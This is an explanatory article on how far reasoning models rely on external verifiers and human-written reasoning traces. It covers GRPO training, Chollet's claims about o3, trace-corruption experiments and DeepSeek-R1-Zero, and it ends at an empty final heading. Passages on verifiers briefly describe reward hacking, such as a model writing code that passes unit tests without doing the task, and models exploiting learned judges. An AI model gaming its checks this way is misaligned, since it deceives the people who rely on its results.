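# How far reasoning models depend on external verifiers and human-written reasoning traces

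## What are verifiers and reasoning traces, and why did reliance on them become an issue?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI drew wide attention to this approach in September 2024 with its o1 model. Developers train such models using examples of reasoning that people wrote or corrected, and verifiers, which judge whether an output is right. Researchers disagree about how much of this outside help the models still need and what they could achieve without it.

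Writing out a reasoning trace can help a model reach the correct answer. In a recorded talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo recalled a 2021 test of GPT-3, an early language model. The problem asked how many kilos of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When the prompt told it to think first, it wrote that the morning came to 203 kilos and the afternoon to 119, then added them to get the correct answer, 322. The model had received no extra training between the two attempts. But prompts like this worked only some of the time, and the traces stayed short.

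### How developers build a reasoning model

Reasoning models start as base models, which have learned only to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. That writing includes textbooks, worked solutions and forum arguments, so a base model has absorbed a good deal of human reasoning before anyone trains it to reason.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, in which the model learns to imitate example traces. Human-labelled traces, which people write, rewrite, or mark as right or wrong step by step, are expensive. *o1 a technical primer* describes a cheaper method, which is to let a model make many attempts, check which ones succeed, and train only on those.

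Then comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which makes a model's own attempts more likely when an automatic verifier accepts them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, set out the usual procedure. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 or 0. An algorithm named GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then computes an advantage *A* for each attempt:

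*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Suppose the verifier accepts two attempts out of eight. The mean score is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore needs enough skill from the earlier stages to succeed occasionally. Advantages depend only on the verifier's scores, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

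The last ingredient is extra computation while the model answers, which lets it write a longer trace or make many attempts and choose among them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports results on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote (the answer on which most attempts agree) over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts and picked the best. The scoring function is a verifier, but majority voting works without one. Researchers also use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. This is the score a model would get if a perfect verifier chose among its attempts, so it can overstate how well the model does without such a verifier.

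Not every developer uses every stage. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes two models that both refine programs over several rounds while answering. Nemotron-3-Nano-CC had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC had only fine-tuning. The pipeline relied on synthetic reasoning data, which is produced by programs and models rather than people.

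| Stage | Where human-written traces enter | Where verifiers enter |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | As worked solutions in the text that the model learns to predict | Usually nowhere |
| Supervised fine-tuning | As examples to imitate, though a model may write these instead | As a filter that drops traces with wrong answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Through habits learned earlier; people's marks on single steps may also train a verifier | As the source of reward for every attempt |
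| Answering | Sometimes as worked examples in the prompt | Optionally, to test attempts or choose among them |

### What counts as a verifier

The simplest verifier is a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer known to be correct. Such a program can still make mistakes. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a program that only matches characters will reject the correct answer, an error called a false negative.

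Unit tests check a computer program by running it on chosen inputs. A tester might give a sorting routine the numbers 3, 1, 2 and see whether it returns 1, 2, 3. A routine that always returns 1, 2, 3 would also pass, which would be a false positive. A model that learned to write such routines because they earn reward would be reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the verifier instead of doing the task.

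Proof checkers are stricter. Lean, the best known, confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. But Gupta and Joshi point out that it checks only the proof of the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement matches the intended problem.

When a program can't check an answer, another language model can judge it. The model might accept "heart attack" where the answer key has "myocardial infarction", or grade an essay against a rubric, a written list of criteria. People can also judge responses. When OpenAI compared o1-preview with its older model GPT-4o on open-ended prompts, human trainers read anonymised pairs of responses and voted for the one they preferred.

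Developers tend to use a program as the verifier when they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a program returns the same score every time using almost no compute, while a learned judge is an approximation with flaws that the model in training can exploit. The guide also acknowledges that verifiable rewards work only for tasks whose results can be checked. Most open-ended requests for help can't be checked this way.

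An external verifier is any verifier other than the model being trained or used. The distinction is not always clear. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI describes how its model o3 often wrote a slow but simple program alongside its fast one and compared their outputs. The computer that ran both programs was outside the model, but o3 decided to run the comparison and chose what to compare.

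Verifiers also differ in what they reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step. In the potato example, a trace might put the morning at 193 kilos and the afternoon at 129. Both figures are wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 322, so the trace would earn an outcome reward, though a process reward should catch the errors. People cannot mark every step of millions of traces, so developers often train a process reward model to do it, and that model also makes errors.

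### Chollet's argument about o3

People began arguing publicly about reasoning models' reliance on verifiers and reasoning traces in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3. The argument began over ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the test.

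In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported for ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of 400 tasks according to the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* ARC Prize had no version trained without those tasks to compare, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much they had helped.

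Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but named two weaknesses. He credited the breakthrough to o3's ability to combine stored patterns into something new, whereas older models could only fetch and apply them. It did this by searching through possible chains of thought, each acting as a program in ordinary language.

The first weakness comes from writing the reasoning in ordinary language. A computer can run a Python program on the example grids and check whether the output is right. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how an earlier entrant, Ryan Greenblatt, used this method. He had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task, used the examples to weed out the bad ones, and scored 43%. A chain of thought cannot be run, so Chollet argued that another model has to judge it, and that this model might judge wrongly on tasks unlike those it had learned from.

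The second weakness, according to Chollet, was that o3 relied on "expert-labeled, human-generated CoT data" (CoT stands for chain of thought) to learn to write and judge its chains of thought. He said it could not learn this in the way that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had learned board games by playing against itself.

### How much of it was guesswork

OpenAI had published very little about how o3 worked. Chollet wrote that "we can only speculate" about the details, and that some kind of evaluator model "presumably" guided its search. Outsiders could not agree on what OpenAI had done with the ARC tasks. *o3*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, first said that o3 had gone through reinforcement learning on them, then withdrew the statement, and later reinstated it.

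Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejected the search theory within hours. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), he argued that o3 was probably one language model, trained with more reinforcement learning than o1, and that the 6 and 1,024 samples were separate attempts followed by a majority vote. ARC Prize's counts of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) fit this reading fairly well. On the semi-private puzzles, both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, as expected if OpenAI ran the same model more times, though the counts for the public puzzles are less even. If Lambert was right, o3 answered without an evaluator model. Chollet's worry would then apply to the vote, since a thousand attempts can agree on a wrong answer.

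Chollet stated his claim about human traces without a "presumably", though the evidence for it was no better. ARC Prize had been more cautious in its post on o1 three months earlier, supposing that the rewards came from automatic verification in areas like mathematics and code, and from human labelling in looser areas such as planning. OpenAI's researchers had given a different account in their October talk. Parascandolo said that people hardly ever write down their inner monologue, so the thought process was hard to find in existing text, and that the solution was to have the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. That account leaves room for some human traces at the start, but it suggests they played a smaller part than Chollet supposed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that was trained without any fine-tuning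 on traces.

Testing o3 again could not settle the matter, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released version accepted images, had less computation available while answering, and had extra tuning for chat and products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, though it had probably been exposed to some of the public puzzles indirectly. It scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The drop from 75.7% can't be attributed to removing the ARC training, since so much else had changed. The December system is best called o3-preview, and claims about it do not automatically hold for o3.

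Chollet's position has since changed. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote that reasoning systems can reliably automate a field when the pretraining text covers enough of the relevant knowledge and the task provides a verifiable feedback signal. These conditions include a verifier but not expert-labelled traces.

The puzzles now distinguish people from machines much less well than they did. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams scored above 85%, with the winner at 91.25%. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments that come without stated rules, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores show that such systems can cope with unfamiliar puzzles, but they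 reveal little about what help went into the training.

### Three senses of dependence

People disagree partly because they use "reliance" to mean several things. A model may need help to learn a skill, to use it, or to check whether a result is right.

A model that needed outside help to learn a skill may not need that help to use it. For example, a model that learned programming from unit tests may later write sound programs where no tests exist.

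When a model needs help to use a skill, the need shows up while it is answering. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, where it generated 10,000 candidate programs per problem. It could submit only 50 per problem, chosen by an elaborate procedure, and scored 213 points. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score was 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The better programs were therefore already among the candidates, but the system could not pick them out without the contest's grader.

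A model that produces the right answer by itself may still need help to know that the answer is right. Many available checks can show that an answer is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks of this kind, which test only necessary conditions, so passing shows only that an answer avoids the errors someone thought to look for.

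Chollet's claim about human traces is about acquiring a skill. His claim about the evaluator mixes the other two, since the same evaluator is supposed to steer the search and certify its results. A model can need a verifier for one of these purposes and not another. If Lambert's reading is correct, o3-preview needed no evaluator to produce its answers but may still have needed verifiers throughout training, and its users had no stronger reason than a vote count to believe any particular answer.

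## What do human-written reasoning traces teach a model?

Chollet's claim that o3 learned from expert-labelled traces assumes that people have to show a model how to reason. To test what a model learns from traces, researchers have mostly damaged the traces, trained a model on them and measured how much worse it does. Models or programs wrote most of the traces in the recent experiments, so the results are better evidence about traces in general than about human authorship.

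### How training on a trace works

In supervised fine-tuning, each example joins a question, a trace and an answer into one text. The model predicts the trace and the answer one token at a time. At each position it sees the example's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, give the usual loss, which is the quantity that training reduces:

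*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the question, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* of the trace and answer, and *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Training averages this sum over all examples.

In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The written solution is that she bakes 8 dozen cookies, which is 12 × 8 = 96, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. If the model has reached "12 × 8 =" and gives "96" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds 0.11.

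The formula is the same whether or not the trace is true. If the solution had given 12 × 8 as 86, training would have made "86" more likely in the same way. The loss also treats a word like "so" the same as a number. A trace could therefore teach arithmetic, facts about the world, a layout, or the habit of writing steps, and we can't tell from a fall in the loss which of these the model has learned.

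### Solutions and marks from people

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built GSM8K. Freelancers hired through Upwork wrote the first thousand problems and solutions, and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped expand the set to 8,500. The contractors could start from questions generated by GPT-3, and OpenAI told them to explain their work as fully as possible. Other workers then solved every problem again, and OpenAI fixed or discarded any they disagreed on. In a further check, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

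Training on the steps made a large difference. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 20.6% of the test problems when OpenAI trained it on full solutions, but only 5.2% when OpenAI trained it to give the answer directly. Still, collecting more solutions looked like a slow way to improve the results. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least 100 times as much training data to solve 80% of the problems, or about 750,000 solutions instead of 7,500.

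For its next large dataset, PRM800K, OpenAI paid people to mark traces instead of writing them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model based on GPT-4 solve competition problems. Labellers marked each step of its solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. OpenAI mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high rating from its current process reward model, because the reward model had certainly misjudged at least one step in each. The training set contained about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions.

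In an early phase, labellers could also write their own step when all the model's suggestions were bad. The resulting solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable-sounding steps that made little progress. OpenAI dropped the option, and that phase supplied only about 5% of the data.

The human marks were used to train only the verifier, not the model that solved the problems. Choosing among up to 1,860 attempts per problem, this verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, it picked a correct one for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Human judgement therefore worked well for choosing between attempts, but these experiments did not test what a solver would learn by imitating people.

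Even marking reasoning steps soon required less human work. Lightman and colleagues used their large verifier instead of human labellers when they trained smaller ones. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes later work that produces step labels automatically or trains step-level verifiers with formal checking tools.

### Letting the model write its own traces

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to reason using very few human-written traces. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The prompt contained ten questions with written-out reasoning. GPT-J then wrote a trace and an answer for each of the 9,741 training questions. The researchers kept only the traces that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved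 model to write a new batch. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

On its own, this loop teaches the model nothing about questions it always gets wrong. For those, STaR gives the model the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. For example, when the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. STaR then removes the hint from the training example, so the model appears to have worked out the answer alone.

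GPT-J scored 36.6% with the ten examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, 60.0% after training on answers alone, and 72.5% with STaR. A GPT-3 about 30 times larger, trained on answers alone, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 5.8% after training on answers alone and 10.7% with STaR. With human solutions, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 had scored about twice as high as STaR, but the two base models differ, so the gap may not come from the human writing.

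STaR replaced human traces but still needed a reference answer for every question. Some traces with bad reasoning still matched the reference answer, since a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues also found that sampling more varied attempts produced more traces with right answers and wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, training on these traces made the model's written working become nonsensical, and the model stopped improving.

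Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions the model had answered correctly. The crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to ones that people had written for an earlier dataset. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get people to write good explanations, not as evidence that GPT-J explained things as well as a person can.

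### A thousand examples

By 2025 there were strong reasoning models to copy from, and researchers began asking how few traces a model needs. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write a trace for each, and chose 1,000 for difficulty, variety and clean formatting. They deliberately kept traces with wrong answers, and their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the set for 26 minutes, and its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

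Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, hardly better than the 50% from the chosen thousand. A random thousand gave 36.7%, which Muennighoff and colleagues take as evidence that careful selection matters. It may well matter, but the exam has 30 problems, so the gap between the random and the chosen thousand is only four problems.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples picked from tens of millions of candidate problems. Its AIME score, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. When they instead trained the model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection of worked solutions, its score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. They blame the uneven quality of the solutions.

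Another experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this. They sorted solutions to 500 problems into five grades. The best solutions explained every important step and included checks of the work, while the worst only listed basic steps. Training on the best grade instead of the worst raised AIME scores by about 15 percentage points. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing human-written traces with model-written ones, because the pool included both. But they graded the solutions without regard to who wrote them, so the result can't show whether human-written or model-written traces are better for training.

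Both groups concluded that the ability was already in the model. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, that the s1 result shows reasoning is latent in pretrained weights. The experiment can't support that claim, because Alibaba had already tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to follow instructions, and some of the ability may have come from that stage.

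LIMO offers some evidence that a few hundred traces are enough only for a model that has already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining. Ye and colleagues used the same 817 examples to train Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design whose pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0% on AIME.

### Damaging the traces

If traces mainly activate something the model already has, errors in them should do little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using 4,618 correct traces written by QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They damaged the traces in different ways, trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version, and averaged each copy's accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

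| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |

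Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The results for shuffled and deleted steps support the claim about structure. The claim about content is less secure, because the gain from traces with wrong answers was 3.2 points smaller than the 9.6-point gain from correct traces, a reduction of a third.

The digit experiment also doesn't show that content is unimportant, because the content may have survived the damage statistically. When 70% of digits are replaced with random ones, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time, since a random digit is sometimes the right one. Each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time, so a model that learns these frequencies still has the right digit as its best guess. Once every digit is random, no digit is more likely than another, and accuracy collapses.

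Yu and colleagues ran a larger version in October 2026 that answers the first objection. They had a small Qwen model attempt each of 3,000 problems 16 times, which produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained several Qwen models and a Llama model (from Meta) on one set or the other. Models trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of those trained only on correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement.

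They also tested two of the models on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained only on wrong solutions to these problems, yet its accuracy on them rose by 21.5 points to 34.6%, almost as much as with correct solutions. If it had mainly memorised the traces, its accuracy should have fallen.

This is strong evidence that a trace can be useful even if its final answer is wrong. It doesn't show that the steps can be wrong throughout, since a single arithmetic slip can spoil an otherwise sound solution. The wrong traces also probably come from harder problems, because a model fails more often on those. In LIMO's experiments, choosing harder problems was enough to raise the AIME score by 16 points. This advantage could hide some of the harm done by wrong steps.

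Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated whether particular habits make a trace useful. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, you can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started out equally poor at the game. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

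The researchers noticed that Qwen often checked its results and abandoned approaches that were failing, while Llama rarely did either. So they fine-tuned Llama on traces full of this behaviour, written by Anthropic's Claude, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen. Traces that showed the same habits but ended in wrong answers worked equally well. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30–35%, so the extra length did not explain the improvement.

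Here a few examples supplied behaviour that reinforcement learning could then strengthen. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement by further pretraining Llama on web pages about mathematics, which they had selected and reworked to bring out the same habits. People had written the original pages, but not as training traces.

### Traces about a different problem

A research group around Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University has gone further and trained models on traces that have nothing to do with the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. A standard search algorithm, A*, solved each maze, and its record of every square it considered served as the trace. Since A* follows fixed rules, a program could check every step that a model wrote.

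The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only the solutions, some also saw the correct traces, and some saw traces swapped at random between mazes. On new mazes of the same type, the models trained only on solutions solved 10.0%, those trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. In a second experiment, using mazes with more open layouts, the model trained with swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained with correct traces.

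These models had no pretraining, so the traces can't have activated an existing ability. The traces also can't have taught the models how to search the maze at hand, because they described a different maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency is what matters. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share grew. This fits the idea that a mixture of relevant and irrelevant traces is harder to learn from than either kind alone, but it doesn't explain why irrelevant traces help at all.

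*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, finds limits to this effect. They trained small models on artificial word problems with precisely controlled difficulty. A model trained on swapped traces still answered 82% of problems correctly within the difficulty range used in training, but most of those problems were short. It solved nearly all that took up to four operations and only 20% of those that took fifteen. On problems harder than any in training, it scored 16–17%, about the same as always answering zero, while a model trained on correct traces scored 58–83%.

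A trace about the wrong problem is good enough when the model can answer correctly without one, but useless when the answer depends on a long chain of intermediate results. The maze results are real, but they do not show that a trace's meaning is unimportant in general.

Even correct training traces did not guarantee sound reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers from the model trained on correct traces came with an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues found that more than half of these invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic and only combined the wrong quantities, which a reader could easily miss.

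### Knowledge or habits?

These results suggest that, for mathematics in large pretrained models, traces mostly switch on a format and habits for which the model already has the ingredients, rather than teaching it new facts and methods. That would explain why a small number of examples is enough, why wrong traces also work and why pretraining matters. Yu and colleagues also trained models only on problems the models already solved at least seven times out of eight, and the models still improved on other benchmarks.

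*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned more from its own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. If models mostly gained knowledge from traces, DeepSeek-R1's should have helped more. The paper attributes the result to the stronger model's unfamiliar style, which means the model being trained has to change how it writes and improve its reasoning at the same time.

The longest traces, however, seem to do more than switch on abilities the model already has. Yu and colleagues also tried a different loss, −*p* in place of −log *p*, which mostly reinforces what the model was already inclined to write. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.01, the usual loss pushes its score for that token up about a hundred times harder than −*p* does. Training with −*p* worked better on simple traces and clearly worse on long, complex ones. This suggests that complex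 traces contain patterns the model has yet to learn, even if it knows the mathematics.

The case that traces teach habits is also weaker outside mathematics. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on science and coding tests, but a medical diagnosis depends on facts that a model may not have, and a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited models that had learned from another model's medical traces. Their answers became more accurate, but their written reasoning got worse, even in cases they answered correctly.

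### What developers have disclosed about paying people

For its early datasets, OpenAI named its sources of labour (Upwork and Surge AI for GSM8K, Scale AI for PRM800K) and described the workers' instructions and the quality checks. Disclosures since 2025 give less detail. DeepSeek has said that people edited some of the traces it used to start training R1. Ye and colleagues say that human experts and several models wrote LIMO's solutions, but don't give the human share. The traces in s1 came from Gemini. No comparable disclosure supports Chollet's statement about o3.

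Hiring mathematicians or doctors doesn't show that a laboratory relies on human-written traces, because experts can do several different jobs. GSM8K's contractors wrote problems and reference answers as well as solutions, PRM800K's labellers mostly just marked steps, and other experts write rubrics. In mathematics, the experiments give a developer little reason to pay for large numbers of handwritten traces. There is more reason to pay for them in a field like medicine, where *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* argues that traces need their own quality control before anyone trains another model on them. Filtering by the final answer won't provide that.

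## Can a model learn to reason without human-written traces?

Every model in the previous section learned from traces, whether people, programs or models had written them. In January 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained without any traces to imitate, only by rewarding right answers. The model came within a few points of OpenAI's o1 on AIME. Researchers have argued ever since about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it had.

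### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek put each question into a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The template included no advice on how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

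The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them by fixed rules. For mathematics problems, it compared the final answer with the reference answer, and for programming problems, it ran the code on a set of tests. An attempt also earned reward for putting its reasoning inside the tags. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had seen models exploit them.

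GRPO then turned the scores into advantages, using the formula given earlier. In a group of four attempts with one right answer, the right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Right answers get larger advantages when they are rarer, so a lucky success on a hard problem changes the model much more than another success on an easy one. In a group of 16 with one right answer, that answer gets +3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. If 15 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets only +0.26.

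To update the model, GRPO adjusts its parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *βD*

Here *A* is the advantage, and *ρ* is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If an update makes the right attempt in the group of four 10% more likely, *ρ* is 1.1 and the first term rises from 1.73 to 1.91. For a wrong attempt, the term rises when the attempt becomes less likely. The clip limits how far one update goes, so with *ε* at 0.2, raising a right attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain.

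The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, where *D* measures the drift and *β* sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek set *β* to just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. Over a long run, the model could therefore move far from where it began.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, and took 512 GPUs about 198 hours. The paper's supplement puts the cost of renting that hardware at $202,000, excluding the cost of pretraining the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

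### R1-Zero's scores beside R1's

At the start of training, the model averaged 15.6% on AIME 2024. By the end it averaged 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote.

DeepSeek also built a more polished model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. It first fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand traces that people had helped to restyle, then applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. After that came a much larger round of fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness. Guo and colleagues report scores along the way:

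| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after the first traces | R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
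| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.9% | 74.1% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

Many articles quote lower figures for R1-Zero from the January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which gives 71.0% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA. The later version in *Nature* gives 77.9% and 75.8%. The reason for the difference is unclear. The most natural explanation is that the preprint scored an earlier snapshot of the model, since Guo and colleagues report that performance jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. But a later snapshot should have changed the other scores too, and R1-Zero's results on LiveCodeBench, on a set of 500 mathematics problems and in the AIME majority vote are identical in both versions.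 DeepSeek may have rerun only some of the tests, or scored them differently. The AIME gap is about two of the exam's 30 problems, so it makes little difference to the argument.

### What the restyled traces added

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-thought. DeepSeek wanted traces that users would enjoy reading. According to the supplement, annotators reworded some of R1-Zero's traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples for rewriting many more, and people checked the results. Humans thus contributed mostly to the wording, since the reasoning came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek warns that the friendly first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

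Imitating these traces raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before any reinforcement learning, consistent with the earlier finding that a few traces can have a large effect. But R1-Zero had scored higher without them. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero by only 1.9 points on AIME and did worse on the Chinese olympiad and GPQA. For mathematics and science, the restyled traces made the model much more pleasant to use but not clearly more accurate.

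In programming, R1 improved at almost every stage. The supplement splits LiveCodeBench by difficulty, and R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy problems. On medium problems, the score rose from 59% for R1-Zero to 73% after training on the first traces, 82% after reinforcement learning and 83% for the finished R1. On hard problems, the scores at the same stages were 17%, 23%, 30% and 34%. The later gains can't be credited to human style, because R1 also trained on about 211,000 further coding examples and had more reinforcement learning. The model trained on only the first traces had neither advantage, and it still outscored R1-Zero. However, DeepSeek had kept only traces with correct final answers, and this filtering may have helped as much as the rewording.

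To make R1 stick to one language, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the right language. It tested the reward's effect on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding it stopped the mixing and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because people prefer readable traces.

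### Knoop's conclusions

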